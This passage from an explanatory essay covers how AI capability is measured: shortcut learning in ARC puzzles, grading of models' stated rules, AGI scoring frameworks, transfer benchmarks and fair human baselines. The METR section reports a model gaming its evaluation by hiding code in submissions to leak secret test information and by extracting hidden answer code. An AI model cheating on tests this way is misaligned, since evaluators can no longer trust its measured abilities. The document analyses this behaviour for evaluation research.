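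The tester can also change surface features while keeping the rule the same. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

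A similar experiment on ARC had a less clear result. A team at the Santa Fe Institute replaced the digits that stand for colours in ARC's files with symbols, such as "?" for 1. Over two runs, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The team suggests that the model had overfitted to the digits, which is plausible, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. Changing which digit stands for which colour would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would remove the familiar colour code while keeping the text just as easy to read.

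### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that many reasoning benchmarks grade only the final answer and don't check whether correct reasoning supports it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the Santa Fe team of Beger, Yi and colleagues had tried to check this for ARC-style puzzles. They asked models to state the rule behind each answer, then graded the rules by hand.

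The test items came from ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the ARC format designed to be easy for people. It covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, which makes 480 items. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received the grids either as digits or as pictures, with or without the ability to run Python code, and had one attempt at each item.

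The human data came from an earlier study, in which online participants saw the puzzles as pictures, drew their answers and described their rules. They got 73% right on the first attempt. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had reported scores of 91% for humans and 25% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark. The 91% figure is most likely higher because those participants had more attempts.

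The team sorted the rules into three groups. Intended rules captured the concept the designers had in mind, unintended rules fitted the examples through some other pattern, and incorrect rules didn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver should output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the values that occur least often. This fitted the examples and produced the right grid, but the team graded it as unintended because it treats the digits as quantities when they are only labels for colours.

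One member of the team graded each rule and another reviewed the grade. To check the grading, four members independently graded the same 192 rules. Pairs of graders agreed on 84.8% of them on average (0.70 after correcting for chance), which is good but leaves some borderline cases.

The table shows the results when models received digits and could run Python. The last four columns divide up the correct grids.

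| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is the least certain because the team couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the rules people gave. If all of the unclassified rules were unintended, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, but that is unlikely. Excluding them gives about 9%.

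On accuracy alone, o3 scores slightly higher than people, but it would probably score lower if a correct grid counted only when it came with an intended rule. Its score would fall from 75.6% to 55%, and the human score would fall from 73% to somewhere between 54% and 68%, depending on how the unclassified rules are counted.

One weakness of the comparison is that people saw colours while the models saw digits. Nobody looking at a picture would think of putting the colours in numerical order. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might take the same shortcuts, but reply that earlier claims about models reasoning like people rested on results with digits. This is a good answer to those claims, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in the table is due to the format.

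With pictures, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. Even with Python, o3 produced correct grids for only 29.2% of the items, but it stated an intended rule for 40.0%. Many of its errors came from misreading the picture, such as getting the grid size wrong. If a model's score collapses when a puzzle's appearance changes, testers should therefore check whether the model failed to find the rule or just misread the puzzle.

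When the team repeated 48 items three times, a model's rule got the same grade in all three runs only 54% to 56% of the time. The overall percentages stayed stable even though individual grades varied, so they describe a general tendency and not a fixed strategy for each item.

### Newer models

All three models in the ConceptARC study date from the first half of 2025. The team didn't grade rules from newer models, so the 27% figure can't be applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Two follow-ups from 2026 cover some models in between, but neither includes grades for the rules models state in words.

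*PotARCin* tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each task in the usual way, a model had to use the rule in five others:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

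The three commercial models solved 84% to 89% of the tasks under the usual scoring. The five models each passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of tasks, which was 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores. The order of the models also changed. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score, 63.4%, but passed all five extra tests on 38.6% of tasks, compared with 20.6% for MiniMax M2.5, which had an ordinary score of 72.9%.

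Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The five tests also have no human baseline, so nobody knows how far people's scores would fall. And each test took place in a new session, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples, whereas a person who had just solved the puzzle would remember it.

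The most useful result comes from models that wrote a correct program for the rule in one session but failed one of the other tests in a separate session. Their wrong answers agreed with their own program only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a correct program will usually conflict with a wrong answer, but it shows that most of these errors did not come from a consistent misunderstanding of the rule.

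In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles based on the ConceptARC concepts. Each has ten test grids instead of three, so that a shortcut is less likely to solve them all by luck. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%.

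Wrong rules and slips both lower this figure, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell how often the model had the wrong rule. A model that had the right rule but slipped on one grid in ten would get all ten right only 0.9^10, or 35%, of the time. An experiment with a much smaller model gives clearer evidence about shortcuts. When trained on three examples of each puzzle, that model solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58.3%. This is probably because three examples often fit several rules, and the extra examples rule out most of the wrong ones.

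### Reading transcripts

A final check is to read the record of what the system did during the test. This matters most when the system can take actions, because it may then gain marks in ways the designers never considered. The nonprofit research group METR (2026) showed how much the result can depend on how the tester treats such cases.

METR gives models more than a hundred software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a person would need, not the time the model spends working.

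METR detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would determine its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

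METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How a tester scores cheating can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks. It succeeds honestly in two, cheats in four and fails in four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 33% (two out of six) if the tester leaves out the four cheating attempts. Only the 60% rate is above 50%, so the estimated horizon extends to tasks of this length only if cheating counts as success.

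Each method also makes an assumption that may be false. Counting cheating as failure correctly measures whether the model did the task as instructed, but it may underestimate ability, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for a different skill from the one METR wanted to measure. Leaving the attempts out can bias the result, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, and the remaining tasks would then be unusually easy for it. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

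METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The lowest puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest would suggest a far more capable model. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the usual method partly measures the model's response to a particular prompt.

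### Whether the route to an answer matters

Nearly everyone would refuse to give a model credit for reading the answer in a hidden file. It is harder to decide whether a model deserves credit when it follows the rules and works out its answers, but in a way no person would.

Beger and colleagues argue that models need to grasp human concepts to generalise well and to explain themselves in terms people understand. In one of their examples, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works when the upper shapes cover much of the bottom one, and it would have worked on every test grid for that puzzle. But it would fail if the top shape were a thin ring, which fills little of its rectangle even with nothing covering it.

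Geirhos and colleagues propose that testers should never credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its success, a rule they adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's principle for studying animals. The rule applies to the overlapping shapes, because a shortcut explains the system's success there.

The opposing view is that a method that keeps working in new situations counts as an ability, however strange it looks. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Beger and colleagues accept that people sometimes want machines to reason in ways unlike their own, for example to find new patterns in protein sequences. It would be odd to deny that a system has a scientific ability just because no scientist thinks the way it does.

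A case in the ConceptARC study supports this view. In a puzzle about what is inside or outside a shape, Gemini used a rule based on whether a cell touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues classify this rule as unintended because it relies on connections between cells and not on the idea of a container. But "connected to the edge" is close to how a mathematician might define the outside of a closed shape, and it works for containers of any outline that don't touch the edge. Gemini's version is flawed because a cell in the middle of a thick object touches no empty area. Its basic idea is still much sounder than the rule about overlapping shapes, although both count as unintended.

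The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both care whether the method will keep working. If testers could try every relevant situation, they could just count successes. They can't, so they need to know something about the method to predict how it will do in untested situations. An unintended rule is therefore a reason to run another test rather than to fail the model automatically. The tester can build a new puzzle on which the intended rule and the model's rule give different answers. With the overlapping shapes, the tester can put a thin ring on top and see which shape the model picks.

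### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

All of this assumes that the tester knows the model's rule. A model could find the answer one way and then write down a plausible rule that fits it. People do something similar when they explain a decision after making it.

Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid the model had drawn. With digits, the rule matched in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's, so the models were not writing rules at random. But many rules can produce the same grid, so a match doesn't show that the model used the rule it stated. In *PotARCin*, models also gave wrong answers that broke rules they had stated correctly, which is a further reason for caution.

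Researchers can also look inside a model. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the examples for each puzzle. They measured how often two puzzles that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had more similar activity than two that used different operations. At the most informative layer, this happened 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. This suggests that the model represents operations in a fairly abstract way, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show the model uses those representations to find the answer. To test that, someone would have to alter the activity and see whether the answer changed to match.

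For the newest models, the main evidence is ARC Prize's account of how GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3. Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand it invented as it played. A note might give the lengths of the moving parts in a mechanism, or a plan to extend one part, retract another and then shorten the first. In another game, Astra recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. ARC Prize describes these notes as symbolic models of unfamiliar environments, with the mechanics written as logical rules.

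The notes are better evidence than a rule that a model writes beside a finished answer. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, so Astra probably depended on them to play the next moves. But the report is qualitative. ARC Prize chose the examples from replays and doesn't say how often the notes were correct or what happened when they were wrong. It also says that other models have behaved similarly, though their notes were less precise.

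We can learn less from the notes about Astra's near-perfect result, because in that run the harness preserved the model's reasoning between moves in a form that ARC Prize can't read. A tester could still learn something about that reasoning by pausing a game, asking Astra to predict the effect of a move it had not yet tried, and comparing the prediction with what happened.

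## Testing breadth and transfer across domains

If a system solves every game in ARC-AGI-3 by the rules the designers intended, testers know that it is very good at small grid games. General intelligence is supposed to cover far more, including problems nobody has thought of yet, but every benchmark has a finite number of tasks. Anyone who calls a benchmark general therefore needs a reason to expect that results on the tested tasks will hold for untested ones.

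### Whether any set of tasks can stand for everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can test ability across all domains. They compare benchmarks that claim to do so to the museum in the Sesame Street book that gave the paper its title. In the book, Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. It has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

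Raji and colleagues compare the museum with ImageNet and with GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks that its makers presented as a general test of language understanding. They set AGI aside, but their argument applies to it even more strongly because the range of tasks is wider.

Raji and colleagues call collections such as GLUE and ImageNet "samples of convenience" because of how their contents were chosen. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and filtered them by practical criteria such as licences and file formats. ImageNet's makers took their categories from an English word database that other researchers had built for another purpose. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

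They also argue more broadly that no dataset can capture everything, because any dataset is finite and reflects somebody's viewpoint. They don't think larger benchmarks would help, because those would still be incomplete.

Choosing tasks for convenience is a more serious problem than testing only a small share of the possible tasks. Suppose a tester lists 10,000 tasks from job descriptions, draws 400 at random and finds that a system can do 320 of them. The estimate for the whole list is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. The error would be about the same if the list had ten million tasks.

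Suppose the tester instead picks 400 tasks that a program can mark automatically. If such tasks make up 30% of the full list, and the system can do 95% of them but only 40% of the others, its true rate is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40% = 56.5%. The test will show about 95%, and a larger sample chosen the same way will not correct the error.

A finite sample can therefore support a claim about a much larger set of tasks, as long as the tester defines the set and states how the sample was drawn. Raji and colleagues would probably accept this, since they want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. They also say that a real test of general abilities would choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of those abilities. But this argument covers only tasks that somebody can list, so it does not justify a claim about every problem a system might face.

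### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on human test results. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests for people now follow it.

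*A Definition of AGI* scores systems on ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, so a system that matched a well-educated adult on all of them would score 100. The examples below are adapted from its sample tasks.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
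| Mathematics | Calculate a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
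| Visual processing | Decide which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into narrower parts, each worth a set number of points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, finding the rule behind some examples is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth 2 each, and planning and adapting to feedback are worth 1 each. GPT-5 lost 2 points on finding rules and 1 on adapting to feedback.

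The framework describes tasks and gives examples of them rather than providing a fixed dataset. Testers can use the best questions available at the time, and a system that answers all the examples has not necessarily mastered the task. This protects the test against memorised answers and partly answers the objection about finite datasets. However, two graders can reach different totals from the same description.

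The project's website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is not a score for Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's 33 authors, estimated in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) that there was a 50% probability of a system scoring at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% probability by the end of 2030.

### Whether the list suits machines

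Salaudeen and colleagues warned that a map of human abilities may not apply to machines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* similarly says that some parts of human cognition will probably not matter for artificial systems, and that those systems will likely have processes that people lack. A test built from a list of human abilities can't give credit for such a process unless the process also helps with a human task.

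The ten abilities are also a selection from the human list. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces 16 broad abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew, including smell, touch and bodily movement. *A Definition of AGI*, which McGrew co-wrote, leaves out physical abilities because it aims to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. That boundary is sensible, but the paper does not keep to it strictly, since it awards a point for moving a mouse pointer quickly and two for reaction times, which depend partly on hardware.

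Aguilera Briones credits the definition with taking its abilities from a theory that AI companies can't rewrite. He adds that testers still have to decide how to adapt the human tests, how to weight the abilities, and what memory conditions to run the system under.

A model's memory score could depend heavily on the test conditions. GPT-5 got zero for storing new information, but software that saved notes between conversations might let it recall an address it was given the day before. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness. It argues that feeding a model an ever longer record of past conversations is expensive and will fail on work that lasts for weeks. A tester who cares only about results might reasonably count the notes as part of the system.

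Another objection is that much of the score depends on stored knowledge. The general knowledge section includes questions on the Congress of Vienna and the Big Five personality traits, and the reading and writing section and the mathematics section also draw heavily on what a model learned in training. These three sections supply 18 of GPT-4's 27 points and 29 of GPT-5's 57. Without them, GPT-4 would have 9 points out of 70 (13%) and GPT-5 would have 28 (40%).

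The paper notes that models do best where training data is plentiful. It defends testing knowledge on the grounds that well-educated adults have it, so any test of whether a machine matches them has to check for it too. This is right under the paper's definition, but under Chollet's, those 30 points mostly measure experience, which counts against the system.

The list may also omit something. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes a language model that made a change its user had asked for, then told the user that the change was a bad idea, like a hairdresser who gives a customer the requested haircut and then says it looks awful. The example suggests a lack of judgement that none of the ten sections obviously tests. But the post concedes that nobody has precisely defined what is missing, so it gives testers nothing specific to add.

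### How to combine the scores

A simple average allows a strong ability to make up for a weak one. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth:

- The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten: (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81%.
- The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root. One of them is zero, so the result is 0%.

A second system that scores 70% on everything has an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean of 70%. It ranks below the first system on the arithmetic mean and above it on the geometric mean, so the choice of formula determines which system counts as more general.

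*A Definition of AGI* takes the arithmetic mean of ten scores but warns that the result can mislead. A system could have a total score of 90% and still have a kind of amnesia because it cannot store memories, so the paper recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants a single number that penalises such gaps. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in memory also limits reasoning and learning. His measure uses a family of averages:

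M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how much high scores can offset low ones. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
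|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%, one point higher than in the original paper.) The two models stay in the same order, but GPT-5 no longer appears more than halfway to 100.

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because it scored zero for memory storage. It comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth of full marks so that the formulas still work. If he had used one-thousandth, it would have been about 31%. He describes the replacement as the smallest ability a test can detect, but nobody has measured it, and the choice would also change the final score.

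The geometric mean is unstable near zero for the same reason. This can be seen by raising the tenth ability in the first example:

| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 81.1% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 72.2% |

If a tester combines scores with a geometric mean, one lucky answer could raise a system's overall score by more than 50 points. The tester therefore needs especially accurate measurements of the weakest abilities, which are often the hardest to measure.

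The formula can also change a ranking of real models. Fourati applies his measure to 17 benchmarks on which Google compared four models in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro comes first, with 67%. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% to 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (39.7% to 42.3%). This reversal depends on one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well a model understands computer screens. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 would be ahead of Claude on both means.

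Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from about 10% to 18% depending on the model version. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average across ten abilities are on different scales, so there is no reason to expect them to be similar.

His argument about bottlenecks is better, but it holds for some abilities more than others. An adult who could never form a new memory would struggle with most unfamiliar work. A deaf adult might score zero on auditory processing and 90% on everything else, and a geometric mean would put that person's general intelligence at zero, which is absurd. Whether a gap is disabling depends on what the person or system can do without the missing ability, and no averaging formula accounts for this. Publishing the score for each ability, with minimum scores for any abilities that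 a particular claim requires, avoids the problem.

### Having many skills without transfer

A system can have breadth without transfer. Suppose a company bundled ten separate programs, one for each ability being tested. The bundle could score well on all ten, but nothing the chess program learned would help the translation program.

Transfer matters because a benchmark can test only a sample of tasks. Knowing that a system has ten skills gives a tester little basis for predicting whether it has an eleventh. But if learning one task regularly helps the system with different ones, the tester has some reason to expect it to handle untested tasks.

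A high score on many tasks can't show that this is happening, because a company may have trained the model on all of them. Testers have to observe the learning:

1. Choose task A and task B so that they call for the same ability but have different solutions.
2. Let one copy of the system learn A, then stop it from learning anything more.
3. Give B to that copy and to an identical copy that never saw A.
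4. Compare their success, and also the time, attempts or examples each one needed.

If the first copy solves 60% of B and the control solves 50%, the gain is 10 percentage points. Without the control, a tester might attribute the whole 60% to the learning. Testing a third copy that spent the same time on unrelated tasks would also help. If it scored 58%, most of the gain would come from getting used to the test rather than from anything specific to A.

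The tasks also have to be different enough that copying a solution from one to another can't succeed. A programmer who pastes last week's code into this week's project may finish quickly without having learned anything general. But if the tasks have nothing in common, a failure to transfer is uninformative, because there was nothing useful to carry over.

### Carrying software skills to new projects

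*EngramBench* (Tan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to programming, following the rule "capability overlap without solution overlap". It has 30 learning projects in six areas of business, such as booking, payments and connected devices, and 13 transfer projects that share no business logic with them.

In one learning project, for example, testers kill a program before it has confirmed that it handled a message. The fix is to preserve the message and make it safe to process twice. A transfer project about reporting incidents needs the same precaution in different code.

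The learning material consists of recorded work on the 30 projects, including mistakes, failed tests and repairs. Software condenses these records into written advice, first as 368 packages and then as 20 general skills. The skills are then frozen. A programming agent receives them and a new project, but has no access to the old code. It works for hours while another language model plays the customer. Hidden tests check the result. One sends 64 identical booking requests at once and passes only if the program creates exactly one booking.

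Tan and colleagues ran four of the 13 transfer projects with GPT-5.5. They compared four conditions, with three runs per project in each:

| Advice given to the agent | Hidden tests passed | Average coding time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.63% | 189 minutes |
| 20 skills from the full records | 51.25% | 84 minutes |
| 20 skills from records with about 70% of the text removed | 52.60% | 92 minutes |
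| 3 basic skills, with the core engineering advice removed | 48.36% | At least 191 minutes |

The improvement in correctness is small and uneven. The published percentages match 242 passes out of 519 without advice and 266 with the full set of skills. One project, EscrowGuard, accounts for 20 of the 24 extra passes, and another project did slightly worse with the advice. With only three runs per project, chance could explain much of this.

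The time saving is more impressive. The agent finished in less than half the time, with about the same number of exchanges with the simulated customer and fewer but larger edits. The version with only three basic skills saved no time, which suggests that the content of the advice mattered, not just having a file of tips. However, Tan and colleagues call that comparison exploratory because they designed it after seeing results from the others.

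The experiment does not show where the useful content came from. The skills worked about as well when the software read only 30% of the records as when it read all of them. Tan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the lessons matters more than the volume of history. But the language model that did the final condensing already contained a lot of knowledge about software engineering, and it might have written much of the same advice without the records. A control in which the model wrote 20 skills without them would help show how much of the advice came from the projects.

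### Carrying puzzle skills to new puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests transfer on material that requires much less background knowledge. Its main experiment uses 25 tasks from ARC-AGI-1. A system is given each task eight times over a sequence of 200 puzzles, often with a long gap between repetitions. A generator produces a new grid each time but keeps the rule the same.

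The system starts with only the first grid of a puzzle. It receives one penalty point for each worked example it requests and one for each wrong answer, with a limit of eight examples and eight wrong answers. If it fails the puzzle, it receives the full 16 points. A system that requests three examples and gives one wrong answer before solving the puzzle receives 4 points, or 25% of the maximum penalty.

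After the sequence, the testers freeze the system and give it two more tests of 100 puzzles each. One has new grids for the 25 familiar tasks, and the other has 100 tasks that were not in the sequence. The control is the same system with its memory wiped before every puzzle. If the control uses 60% of its budget on a test and the frozen system uses 45%, the frozen system has saved (60 − 45) / 60, or 25%.

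Most of the results come from two models, Qwen3.5-9B and the more capable GLM-5.3 Flash:

| What the system kept | Model | Saved on familiar tasks | Saved on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The examples it had bought | Qwen | 37% | −1% |
| Its own notes in a harness | Qwen | −1% | −1% |
| A program for each task | Qwen | 65% | 3% |
| Notes and programs, with expert instructions | GLM | 74% | 7% |
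| Changes to the model's weights | Qwen | 57% | 29% |

On unseen tasks, only the 29% saving is clearly different from zero. The other methods could save a lot on familiar tasks without helping on new ones, and a benchmark that tested only familiar tasks would not have shown this difference.

The weight changes came from training Qwen to imitate GLM. As Qwen worked through the puzzles, GLM generated the actions it would have taken in the same situations, and Qwen was trained on those. Training on 50 tasks raised the saving on unseen tasks to 40%, but training on 100 produced no further gain.

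Part of the improvement came from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen tasks inside the harness and 31 in a simpler set-up without coding tools. After training, it solved 47 to 52 inside the harness, which is still a substantial gain over 31, the fairer baseline. Qwen also had a stronger model's help throughout, so the result shows that lessons from some puzzles carried over to others, but not that Qwen could have worked them out alone.

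The notes failed partly because of the software around the model. In one run, GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but the harness displayed only six entries at a time and selected them without information about which task came next. The model received the relevant rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. This explains poor results on familiar tasks better than it explains poor results on unseen ones. Even when expert instructions got the notes working well, the notes saved little or nothing on new puzzles.

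These results give some support to the distinction *A Definition of AGI* draws between saving information and learning from it. A harness with good notes could help a model answer many questions about yesterday's conversation without making it any better at new problems. But Lenton and colleagues mostly tested small models on the easiest version of ARC-AGI, and a stronger model might write more useful notes. The advice in EngramBench did appear to help with new projects, possibly because a precaution against crashes applies to many programs, while the rule for one ARC puzzle rarely solves another.

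### How far the skills travel

Both benchmarks test transfer between similar tasks. The projects in EngramBench use the same programming tools, and every task in this version of Continual-ARC is a grid puzzle. The software that generates the 25 learning tasks builds its rules from a shared library of 160 basic operations, and the unseen tasks use many of the same ideas. A positive result on either benchmark is evidence that a system can apply a skill to a new case within one domain, but it would not show that learning grid games helps a system repair software or plan a journey.

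To test for transfer between distant domains, a tester could let one copy of a system learn a set of unfamiliar games, then see whether it learns an invented programming language from fewer examples than a copy that had spent the same time on something else. Failure would not necessarily show a lack of general intelligence, because people often fail such tests too. In 2016, Daniel Simons and colleagues reviewed studies of brain-training games and found good evidence that people improved at the games themselves, but little evidence that the practice helped with distantly related tasks or everyday life. A tester who requires distant transfer of a machine should therefore put people through the same test.

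## Comparing machines with people under fair conditions

A tester who gives people and a machine the same test still has to decide which people take part, how many attempts count, how to measure effort and what software surrounds the model. Any of these decisions can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### Which people to compare with

Which people a machine should be compared with depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. ARC Prize tests members of the public because it wants to know whether machines can learn new things as well as ordinary people can. Members of the public would be a poor comparison for *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems design research experiments. *TasteVal* recruited 24 people with research experience related to their tasks, and paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They worked within fixed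 limits on time and computing power, and could use AI to write code but not to design experiments or interpret results.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can build other AI agents. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and both could use Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the competing agent. The agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. Because the people could use the model too, this result is weak evidence of how the agent would do against people working alone.

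Familiarity with the test also affects whether the comparison is fair. *VISTA* (2026) had a novice and an expert play its games. The expert had studied the rules and practised the controls, so only the novice's results could serve as the reference for first-time play.

A tester can also set the human baseline too low by accident. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires developers to state how much time human participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also explain how they motivated participants to do well. If participants were rushed or bored, a model could look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is.

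### How many attempts count

People and machines need the same number of attempts, because more attempts raise a score. Their attempts also need to be combined in the same way. *TasteVal* sets its human baseline at the best attempt on each task. Suppose a machine and two people are equally good, and each attempt is equally likely to score 40, 50 or 60. The average attempt scores 50, but the better of two attempts averages 54.4. A tester who compared the machine's average with the better person's score would wrongly put the machine 4.4 points behind on average.

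*AppSci-Bench* compares each person with the average of three successful attempts by the agent. Leaving out failed attempts raises the agent's average. An agent that scored 60 three times and failed once would average 60 without the failure and 45 with the failure counted as zero.

In a test of learning, a person's second attempt at a game partly measures memory of the first. ARC Prize therefore counts only a person's first play of each ARC-AGI-3 game. It excluded data from people who played early versions online from official scoring because some of them may have played anonymously before logging in, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains.

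### How people can score both 60% and 100%

According to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, typical people scored 60% on average on ARC-AGI-2, and at least two people solved each task within two attempts. Both can be correct because 60% is the average person's score, while the solutions to each task could come from anyone in the group.

Suppose five people try the same five puzzles and each solves two. If their successes are spread evenly, every puzzle has two solvers. The average person scores 40%, but together the group solves 100% of the puzzles.

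A larger group of people is more likely to score 100%, even if its members are no better at solving puzzles. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two people solve it is 47% in a group of five, 85% in a group of ten and 99% in a group of 20.

A machine that solved 60% of ARC-AGI-2 would match the average test-taker, but a chart that put "humans" at 100% would show it far behind. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a term for this kind of mistake, "anthropofabulation", which the philosopher Cameron Buckner introduced in 2013. It means judging other minds or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

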